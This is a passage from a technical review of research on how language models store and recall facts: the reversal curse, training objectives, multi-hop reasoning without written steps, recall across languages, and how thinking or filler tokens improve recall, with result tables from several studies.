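All these remedies make the model predict the first name with the second in view. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether this is what makes them work. They compared two objectives. One is the standard method for restoring hidden words. The other gives a left-to-right model a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, which the model must predict. They then repeated the training but never hid the source, which is the name that came first in the original fact. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly:

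| Test | Restoring hidden words | Left-to-right, with a masked copy | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

When the model wasn't trained to predict the source, it no longer succeeded at all, so the apparent reversal looks less like an inference. A masking objective turns the single sentence "A is B" into two prediction tasks, one with B as the answer and one with A, so the model doesn't need to infer the second from the first.

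A model could still store both directions as one fact, so Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside the models. For 20 facts, they compared activity in the feed-forward layers when a model was about to produce B from A and when it was about to produce A from B. If the model used one stored fact for both, the two patterns should be more alike than those for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to judge, from the difference between two patterns, whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and some other fact. In the left-to-right models, it could not distinguish reverses from unrelated facts. In the models that restored hidden words, it mostly confused reverses with other facts about the same source.

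These results fit two separate entries better than one shared entry, but they don't prove that the entries are separate. The two questions have different answers, so even a shared fact would produce somewhat different activity just before the answer, and a simple classifier would miss a more complicated relation between the patterns. The models also showed some generalisation, since they never saw the tested facts worded as reverse questions and had to learn from other facts how such questions work. However, they had already had to find A from B during training.

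If training stores the two directions of a fact separately, the model must be trained on each, and correcting one may not change the other. If training stored both as one fact, a model that learned a fact in one direction would also learn the reverse without extra training.

### Reversal without training on the reverse

Wang and Sun report the clearest case of that second kind. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts about abstract entities, each with its own learned vector instead of a name. The training data gave every fact in both orders for one group of entities, and in only one order, chosen at random, for the other. Even models with a single layer did well on the missing orders, and mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the model's depth and the number of entities. This measure averages 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's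 ranking, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1 and a model that always ranks it second scores 0.5.

This shows that the proof by Zhu and colleagues does not extend to every one-layer transformer. The likely reason is that Wang and Sun's models could adjust their word vectors and had at least 2,500 entities and three million training steps to learn the rule. The result may somewhat overstate how well the models learned it, because Wang and Sun report each model's best score on the test facts at any stage of training. It may also depend on details that nobody has identified. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-word model from scratch on a similar task with 1,000 entities and nearly 40,000 training sequences, and it scored close to zero.

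Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy fell to 0.0 percent at every depth they tried. The facts and the rule were the same as before, so the failure must have come from having to read and write names.

To test their explanation, they built a model that predicts concepts instead of words. Its lower layers turn a name into an internal vector, and its upper layers predict the vector for the answer. Training moves this prediction towards the vector the lower layers compute for the right name and away from the vectors for other names. The model therefore represents a person the same way whether their name is the cue or the answer, and it could reverse many facts it had seen in only one order.

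It still did worse as the network got deeper or as more people shared a name. Wang and Sun put this down to overlap between representations. If a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the patterns of activity that produce them, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η |α|² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

where −g_a and −g_b are the directions in which training should move a and b. The second term is interference: whatever the model learns about b also moves a, in proportion to the overlap α · β. With twenty people to each name token, some of the deeper models fell to near zero. A special memory layer that gives each name almost its own storage improved results greatly, while ordinary layers of nearly the same total size did not. Adding the memory layer to a standard word-predicting transformer didn't help at all.

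This is good evidence for the binding explanation, but the fix is far from general. Wang and Sun had to tell the model where names begin and end. Their memory layer is also built on the assumption that each name belongs to one concept and each concept has one name, but in ordinary text a person may appear as "Tom Cruise", "Cruise" or "the star of Top Gun".

A less drastic change also produces some reversal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about 100 invented married couples. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, the questions asked for the name of Alice's husband (Bob), the wife of Alice's husband (Alice) and the name of Bob (Bob). The last two add no information about who is married to whom. When asked for Bob's wife, the model answered correctly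 about half the time, but it almost never did so when trained only on the first type of question.

Part of their mathematical explanation fits into a small table, which shows how strongly each name as a cue should support each name as an answer:

| | Cue: Alice | Cue: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 | ? |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The marriage fills the lower left corner of the table, linking Alice to Bob, and the statements that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob fill the diagonal. Under the proof's conditions, training favours the simplest table that fits the data, roughly one whose rows are multiples of each other. Putting a 1 in the remaining corner makes the rows identical, so the model learns the link from Bob to Alice without being trained on it. The words "husband" and "wife" then determine which name to give. If the data filled only the lower left corner, the simplest table would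 have zeros everywhere else, and the missing link from Bob to Alice would be the reversal curse.

The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the one for "husband", so the inverse relation is in effect built into the model from the start. In the experiment, accuracy was near 100 percent for names of one token but about 10 percent for names of three. With plain statements like "The name of Alice is Alice", the fine-tuned model never learned to reverse. It also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

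These two studies show that a model can learn to reverse a fact without ever having to predict A from B. They are consistent with a weaker reading of Coda-Forno and colleagues' result, that A must be an answer somewhere in training. Alice is the answer to the question about her husband's wife. In Wang and Sun's data, each entity took part in several relations, so nearly all of them must have been the answer to some other question. The best fit to all the results is probably that the model needs both practice in producing A and something that links A as an answer to A as a cue. Training the model to predict A from B removes the need for this link, and is so far the most dependable method for ordinary names.

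### What ordinary text supplies

Standard next-word training does nothing special to link the two directions of a fact, so a model mostly depends on its training text to state the fact in both orders. Common facts probably appear in both, but Golovneva and colleagues point out that the frequency of facts falls off steeply, and many appear only once or a few times. Suppose that writers stating a fact about A and B put A first 80 percent of the time and choose the order independently. A fact that appears once then has an 80 percent chance of never appearing with B first. That chance falls to 33 percent for a fact that appears five times and about 1 percent for one that appears twenty times. The true chances are probably higher, because writers copy each other and so their choices of order aren't independent.

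A developer who knows which facts matter can add training examples that state them in the missing order, and researchers have done this to help models name the triggers of their own learned behaviour. Reversing all the training text would also cover facts that nobody has thought to list, but the evidence that this works on real text is weaker. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, one on two trillion tokens of normal text and others on one trillion tokens in both directions. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the best reversed model was right on the first try 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the normal model. With ten tries, the rates rose to 10.4 and 3.9 percent. The normal model, which saw twice as much distinct text for the same amount of computing, scored slightly higher on standard benchmarks.

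## What else does recall depend on, and when does writing things out fix it?

A model can also fail to recall a stored fact because the question is worded differently, covers only part of the fact, or is in another language. Most of these failures are easier to repair than reversal, because the model can write something down before answering. Writing helps when a series of cues connects the question to the fact and each cue already leads forward to the next. If one link is missing, more writing usually doesn't help.

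### Wording

The high scores of Allen-Zhu and Li's models on forward questions depended on variety in the training text. The part of *Physics of Language Models* on storage compares models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person with models trained on only one. On questions about people left out of the question practice, the models with five biographies scored 96.6 percent and those with one scored 9.7 percent.

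The low-scoring models had stored the facts. When they continued a biography from their training text, they got the first token of each detail right more than 99 percent of the time. Larger models and more training didn't help, even with 1,350 passes over every biography.

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each detail from a model's internal activity at several points in a biography. In a model trained on one biography per person, the classifier for employers was right only about 2 percent of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. In a model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, accuracy was nearly 100 percent as soon as the person's name had appeared.

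So the first model had learned something like "whoever has this birth date, birthplace, university and subject works at Meta" instead of linking the employer to the person. The name was only a small part of the cue. The only detail the model could often recall, about a third of the time, was the birth date, which always came straight after the name. Shuffling helps because it breaks up the fixed sequence. Five rewordings in the same order raised average accuracy to 41 percent, while one wording in five different orders raised it to 70 percent.

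Writing out the biography should fix this failure. The name is a poor cue for the employer but a good cue for the biography's first sentence, and each sentence is a cue for the next, so the model could recite the biography until it reached the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li's practice questions trained the models to answer immediately, so the 9.7 percent is not evidence about whether reciting works.

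Wording probably affects recall less in large commercial models, because their training text states most well-known facts in many ways. Calderon and colleagues found no effect of phrasing on recall of facts from Wikipedia. Stating some facts in several ways can also help a model recall facts it saw stated only one way. When only some of the invented people had several biographies, accuracy also rose for those with only one.

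### Parts of a fact

In the companion paper on using stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may correctly give a person's birth date as October 2, 1996 and still fail when asked only for the year. In the training text the year always followed the month and day, so those words are part of the cue for recalling it. If the model writes out the whole date, it also gets the year right.

The order of two separate facts can matter in the same way. In one set of biographies, the employer always came before the city where the person worked, which was the city of the employer's headquarters. Models trained on this text did almost perfectly when they had to name the employer and then the city, because having already written the employer gave them the cue they needed for the city. Accuracy fell sharply when they had to name the city first. Shuffling the sentences in training made both orders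 easy.

### Position in a text

People also find it hard to give the sentence before a given one, so Allen-Zhu and Li supplemented their *Pride and Prejudice* test with Chinese idioms and poems, choosing tasks that many people who finished high school in China would find simple. In these 2023 results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled to go backwards on the added tasks too.

The Bible was the exception because verse numbers gave the model another route, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason. With a novel, a model could in principle recite the chapter from its first line until it reached the given sentence, by which point it would have written out the sentence before it. People often do something similar when they can't say which letter comes before Q, starting a few letters earlier and reciting until they reach it.

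But a longer route is more likely to fail. GPT-4 produced the next sentence correctly 65.9 percent of the time, so if its errors were independent, it would get through ten sentences in a row about 1.5 percent of the time. The verse-number route takes only three steps, one of which is subtracting 1.

### Language

A model may recall a fact in English but not in Japanese. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) calls this a language-binding effect, because the fact stays tied to the language of the input. The failure is common even for facts that probably appear in the training text in both languages.

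Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested how far thinking in another language helps. They used six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 17 languages. The table gives their most detailed results, for facts about subjects that Wikipedia covers in all the languages of the test:

| How the model answered | Percent correct |
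|---|---|
| At once | 54.6 |
| After thinking in the question's language | 62.1 |
| After thinking in English | 66.2 |
| After thinking in a language it chose | 70.4 |
| Most common answer of 13 attempts in the question's language | 61.2 |
| Most common answer of 13 attempts in languages it chose | 75.0 |

The model chose a language by first reasoning about where the fact came from. This helped especially in languages where its accuracy had been low. Accuracy rose from 39.3 to 66.8 percent in Japanese and from 66.5 to 75.5 percent in English, narrowing the gap from 27 points to 9.

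Thirteen attempts in the question's language did no better than one, so the benefit of changing language doesn't come simply from more computation. A second set of questions covered facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language. There, thinking in the question's language added 6 points, and thinking in a language the model chose added 15. Telling the model which language the article was in worked slightly worse than letting it choose (51.0 against 53.1 percent).

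When the models tried every language on this second set, counting a question as correct if any attempt was right raised the score by more than 44 points, but the best method of choosing among the answers raised it by only about 21. Diskind and colleagues point out that the higher figure includes some lucky guesses. Keeping the attempts separate also mattered. A model that answered in one language and then continued in another within the same chain of thought kept its first answer 99 percent of the time, so a wrong answer already written down also acts as a cue.

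Names seem to be a large part of the problem when models recall facts across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models recall facts more consistently across two languages when they can match the names of people and things between those languages. *PolyFact* (2026) describes two places where recall can fail. The model may not get from the prompt to a representation that its languages share, or it may get there but fail to produce the right word in the answer's language. Writing can help with both, since the model can translate the question, answer it, and translate the answer back.

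That only works if the model can translate the name. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gave an English model further training on Persian text, after removing every mention of the people and things in the test questions. Persian and English share almost no vocabulary and have different scripts. When the wrong options were hard to rule out by loose association, there were very limited signs that facts had carried over from English. Such a model might still work out an English spelling from the sound of the Persian name, but otherwise it has no English name to write down as a first step.

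### Comparing stored facts

Answering some questions, such as which of two people was born first, requires working something out from stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by giving each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, then asking models whether one invented person had studied a luckier subject than another. The models could recall 98 percent of the people's subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them on comparisons between 50,000 people, then tested them on others.

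| Task | Chance | Answering at once | Writing the stored facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which person studied the luckier subject? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| By how much is one subject luckier? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The written hint named only the two subjects, such as "Communications; Music", without their scores. Once both names were in the context, the model could do the rest without writing anything more. Training with hints half of the time did not teach it to manage without them, and its accuracy without a hint was still only 55.0 percent. Even on the month question, which involves sorting twelve words into two groups, the model needed 10,000 practice examples to reach about 76 percent without a hint.

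With hints, almost all the remaining errors came from recall. When a model had to subtract one person's birth month from another's, it wrote each month correctly 78.1 percent of the time. At that rate, it should get both months right in 61 percent of cases, and guessing in the rest would raise its expected accuracy to 64.2 percent. Its measured accuracy was 61.5 percent.

GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with real people. It gave the birth dates of a group of celebrities correctly 99 percent of the time, but compared those dates correctly only 71.1 percent of the time when it didn't write them down first. For people born between 1900 and 1910, its accuracy on these comparisons fell to 52.3 percent. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the training text contained fewer examples for those years. These comparisons may also be harder because an approximate birth date isn't enough to compare people born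 in the same decade, as it is for people born decades apart.

This description is out of date. In January 2023, the forecaster Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with such questions, and suggested testing them on the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, put this question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 128 times each, with no written steps, and both models answered correctly every time. On a larger set of sums of an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 scored 85.1 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.5 percent.

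### Using one stored fact to find another

When a question asks for a sum, the model can look up both numbers at the same time. It can't do so when the answer to one look-up is the cue for the next, as in the question about the Nobel Prize and Taylor Swift's year of birth. Researchers call this second kind a two-hop question.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models also practised answering combined questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born, for 450 such pairs of facts, and were tested on another 243. They recalled the separate facts perfectly, and they answered the combined questions well if they could write down the spouse's name first. If they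 had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the probabilities could be measured, the right city was no more probable than a random one.

One possible reason, raised at Evans's 2023 talk, is that the first fact emerges in too late a layer for the model to use it. Balesni and colleagues point out that if this were the whole problem, accuracy would be around 50 percent, because facts scattered at random among the layers would be in a workable order about half the time. They also tested the idea by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into the higher ones. Accuracy stayed at chance, as it did when they tried to train a middle layer to represent the spouse's name.

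The models did better when both facts were in the same training document. They may not have needed two look-ups in that case, because "Showing" then appears soon after "Russ" and the model can link them directly. They also did better when both facts were in the prompt, though even this skill takes a lot of training. In a November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave newly trained models three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33 percent of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent at best, and 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

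The result that best explains the failure came from combining invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. Without writing out its reasoning, the model was right about 20 percent of the time. It could answer only about 65 percent of the questions about the real languages alone, so its score was nearly a third of what was possible.

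Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in the name that links the two facts. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", but the second look-up needs the representation the model forms when it reads "Hay". Wang and Sun explain the reversal curse in much the same way. Writing the name out avoids the problem because the model then reads it before the second look-up.

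Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence for this in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Shi taught them, for example, that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new citizenship at least 97 percent of the time, but answered the two-hop question correctly only about 30 percent of the time. When the facts came from their original training, they answered just over 50 percent of two-hop questions correctly.

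Shi then looked at the model's internal activity at the phrase that stood for the country. In the middle layers, where the second look-up takes its input, this activity usually still resembled the old country more than Japan. Replacing only this activity with the pattern produced when the model reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence raised one model's accuracy from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. When Shi trained the models to form that pattern themselves, they answered 62 to 71 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. An old fact competes with the new one in these tests, which may make them harder than learning about a stranger. But they show that the second look-up was intact and lacked only a usable cue.

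### How far newer models get without writing

Balesni and colleagues warned that fine-tuned facts might give too bleak a picture. Real facts have the opposite problem, since the training text may already contain the answer to the combined question. Greenblatt tried to avoid this by joining facts that have little to do with each other, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" These are the percentages of correct answers without written steps:

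| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

Greenblatt measured the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after each question. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent and its three-hop score from 18 to 34 percent. The numbers contain no clue to the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to calculate before it replies. Some of the benefit of a written chain of thought may therefore come from its length rather than from the facts in it.

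OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, again from OpenAI, with no reasoning tokens. To answer one question, a model had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description that took more steps to resolve:

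| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra, percent correct | GPT-5.6 Sol, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with "Ulm" replaced by "the birth city of Albert Einstein" | 20 | 0 |

This is a small, informal test, with 20 to 50 attempts per question. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three.

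Subramani's tentative explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its calculation through the same layers more than once. A fact that emerges late in the first round could then serve as a cue in the second. But looping alone does not seem to be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts. Both standard and looped versions failed on almost all two-hop questions whose middle name had never appeared in a two-hop example. Two of their three new designs answered nearly all of these questions by passing the middle name to the second loop as an ordinary input word, in effect writing it down inside the model. However, these designs did this well only when trained on answers alone. With ordinary training on every token, their accuracy rose and then fell.

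Recall now seems to limit Astra more than the number of steps does. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100 percent without writing on a task that involves following a chain of up to ten look-ups, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5. The task tests following links, not remembering them. Older models show the same contrast. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question.

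A written chain of thought is therefore less necessary for ordinary facts than it was in 2023, but it is still useful. *Omanic* (2026) found that when a model could answer each step of a question separately, it got the whole question right only about 60 percent of the time without writing out the steps.

### Missing links

Ordinary text mostly states the links in these multi-hop questions in the direction the model needs. For example, many pages about Belgrade name its airport. The high scores therefore show that newer models can follow more links in a row without writing out the steps, but they don't show what happens when text states one of the links in the opposite direction.

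Writing things out doesn't reverse the direction in which a model can recall a fact. Suppose a model has to name the invented person born on a certain date, and starts by writing down whatever else it can recall from the date. At best it would recover the rest of the biography, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models couldn't produce the name even when the prompt supplied all those details. The details led only to other details, so the model would have to guess names and check each one instead.

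## How many single facts can a model recover by thinking first?

Most factual questions, such as where Oasis played their first gig, require a model to recall only one fact. Thinking first still helps, even though there are no intermediate steps to work out. Calderon and colleagues measured how much it helps using WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Each fact comes with ten questions: two for encoding, four for recall (two forward and two reverse), and multiple-choice versions of the four recall questions. The researchers put the questions to 13 models from OpenAI and Google, with thinking on and off, and graded more than four million answers.

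A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the questions and used web search to reject any with more than one right answer. People then checked the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They also checked a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, and found three errors. Faulty questions probably explain only a few of the failures below.

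### What the models had stored and what they could recall

Under the definition in WikiProfile, a model knows a fact if it answers each of the four recall questions correctly more than half the time. Combining this with the encoding test gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
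|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they had encoded but could not recall 26 to 34 percent of them, and thinking reduced this to 11 or 12 percent. The true figure with thinking is slightly higher, because a fact counts as known in the profiles if the model recalled it with or without thinking, and thinking occasionally stops a model from recalling a fact it can recall without it.

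A model's size mainly affects how many facts it stores. Among Gemma 3 models, Google's small open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the largest had far fewer encoding failures than the smallest. But it had more than twice as many recall failures, because it had stored many more facts to fail to recall.

Facts from obscure pages show the same split between storage and recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, almost as many as the 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6 percent from the most-visited. Thinking added 20.1 points for the least-visited pages and 11.3 for the most-visited, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

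WikiProfile can count a fact as a recall failure even if the model often recalls it. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions perfectly and gets the fourth right in four of eight attempts. Its grade of 0.5 on that question misses the threshold, so the fact counts as a recall failure. But if each attempt has an even chance of success, asking the fourth question ten times would produce the right answer at least once 99.9 percent of the time. A fact is effectively unreachable only if the model is so unlikely to produce it and recognise it as right, within a stated amount of reasoning, that it behaves as if it did not know the fact. WikiProfile doesn't test for this, so apart from the small undercount, the 11 or 12 percent is an upper limit on the share of its facts that are both encoded and effectively unreachable.

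### Recall or deduction?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find a fact it has already stored. Among facts they could not recall directly, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of those they had encoded but at most about 20 percent of those they had not. This gap should be small if the models were mainly working out the answers from other facts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that has encoded a fact has probably also stored more about the same topic, and so has more to deduce the answer from. The researchers concede that deduction would produce some of the difference, but they reply that the questions are about single facts and leave little to deduce.

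The researchers also considered whether thinking just makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. In that case, models would get more questions right at least once in eight attempts but would not become more consistent. The models trained to think improved on both measures. The Gemma 3 models have no such training, and the researchers only prompted them to reason step by step. Most of these got more questions right at least once but fewer right nearly every time, which suggests that their answers had become more varied. Training may therefore be what makes thinking useful for recall, although the two groups of models also differ in size and in many other ways.

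### What thinking does when there is nothing to work out

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for the cause. They used three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, then

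pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 1 percent, the model will almost always fail on a single attempt but has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. That chance falls to 1 percent if *p* is 0.01 percent. A high *k* therefore detects facts that a model can produce but rarely does.

The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and half from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of X?" The advantage of thinking lasted up to 100 attempts and often grew along the way. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k (the share of questions answered correctly at least once in *k* attempts) at some values of *k*. So thinking brought out answers that were very unlikely to appear otherwise. If it had only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage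 would have shrunk as *k* grew, because the models would eventually have produced those answers without thinking.

Despite these gains, a user might see a wrong answer. A model gets a perfect score at *k* = 100 even if only one of its 100 answers is right, and it would still need a way to pick out that answer.

About 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact. Thinking did not help more on the rest, which require several steps or some reasoning, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

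Thinking helps partly because it puts more text before the answer, whatever that text says. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Compared with answering at once, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit came partly from the length. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect, because each extra token gives the model another forward pass to compute with before it answers. Greenblatt's rows of numbers, which improved Gemini 3 Pro's scores on multi-hop questions, probably worked in the same way.

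When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned to search the web. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the short filler.

On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, but results got steadily worse at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. No amount of filler did as well as real reasoning on a measure that gives more weight to high values of *k*. For a single attempt, however, the difference was small. Real reasoning scored 27.9 percent on nearly the same set of questions, so filler alone provided most of the gain.

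The rest of the benefit seems to come from factual priming, in which the model writes down related facts that serve as cues. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, while filler of the same length helped much less. Some of the facts still mentioned the answer in passing, which could have been a hint. When the researchers removed every such mention, the benefit shrank but stayed well above that of filler.

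One of their examples is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers gave it the first nine kings and switched reasoning off, it again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king. The names of the nine previous kings are a better cue for Birendra's name than "tenth king of Nepal". Listing the kings is much like reciting a biography from the beginning to reach the employer, but related facts can also help when they don't form a sequence.

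### When more thinking doesn't help

The facts a model generates as cues while reasoning can be false, and its final answer is then right less often. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts were true, and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

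Hard questions probably account for much of this gap, since they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. To account for this, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. False facts still did harm, but apparently less than the raw figures suggest. Using only reasoning that contained facts, all of them true, would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. But the researchers checked the facts with a search engine, and a model that has one could look up the answer instead.

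*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer thinking barely improved accuracy in most of the 14 models tested. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. For some models, including GPT-5 mini, longer thinking led to more false answers. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short.

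This finding is consistent with the WikiProfile results, which compare thinking with no thinking. Together with the filler experiment, it suggests that most of the benefit for single facts comes within the first thousand tokens or so. A model that has not recalled a simple fact by then is unlikely to recall it by continuing in the same way.

### Right answers that models never produce

Some correct answers don't appear even in 1,000 attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

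The researchers then added the right answer to each list by hand and tested whether the model's internal activity set it apart from the wrong ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity after the model has processed a question and a possible answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. The probe's training used other questions, so it could not have learned the answers itself. To score a model on a question, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and computed

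K = pairs in which the right answer ranks higher / all pairs

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo", which the researchers accepted as correct, about 1 percent. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The list had two right and four wrong answers, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability put the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

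Across the three models, the probe's average K was 40 percent higher than that of the best method based on the model's output. The difference ranged from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2 percent under a stricter rule that excluded questions where the model had given the right answer in different words or gave it a probability of 1 percent or more.

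Luck may explain some of these cases. If a model keeps repeating the same few wrong answers, a probe that ranks answers at random will sometimes put the right one first. The probe is also given the answer, so it tests recognition rather than recall. Still, the results show that 1,000 failed attempts do not prove that a model hasn't stored a fact, and that choosing between answers is only part of the difficulty. Using the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, but accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among them.

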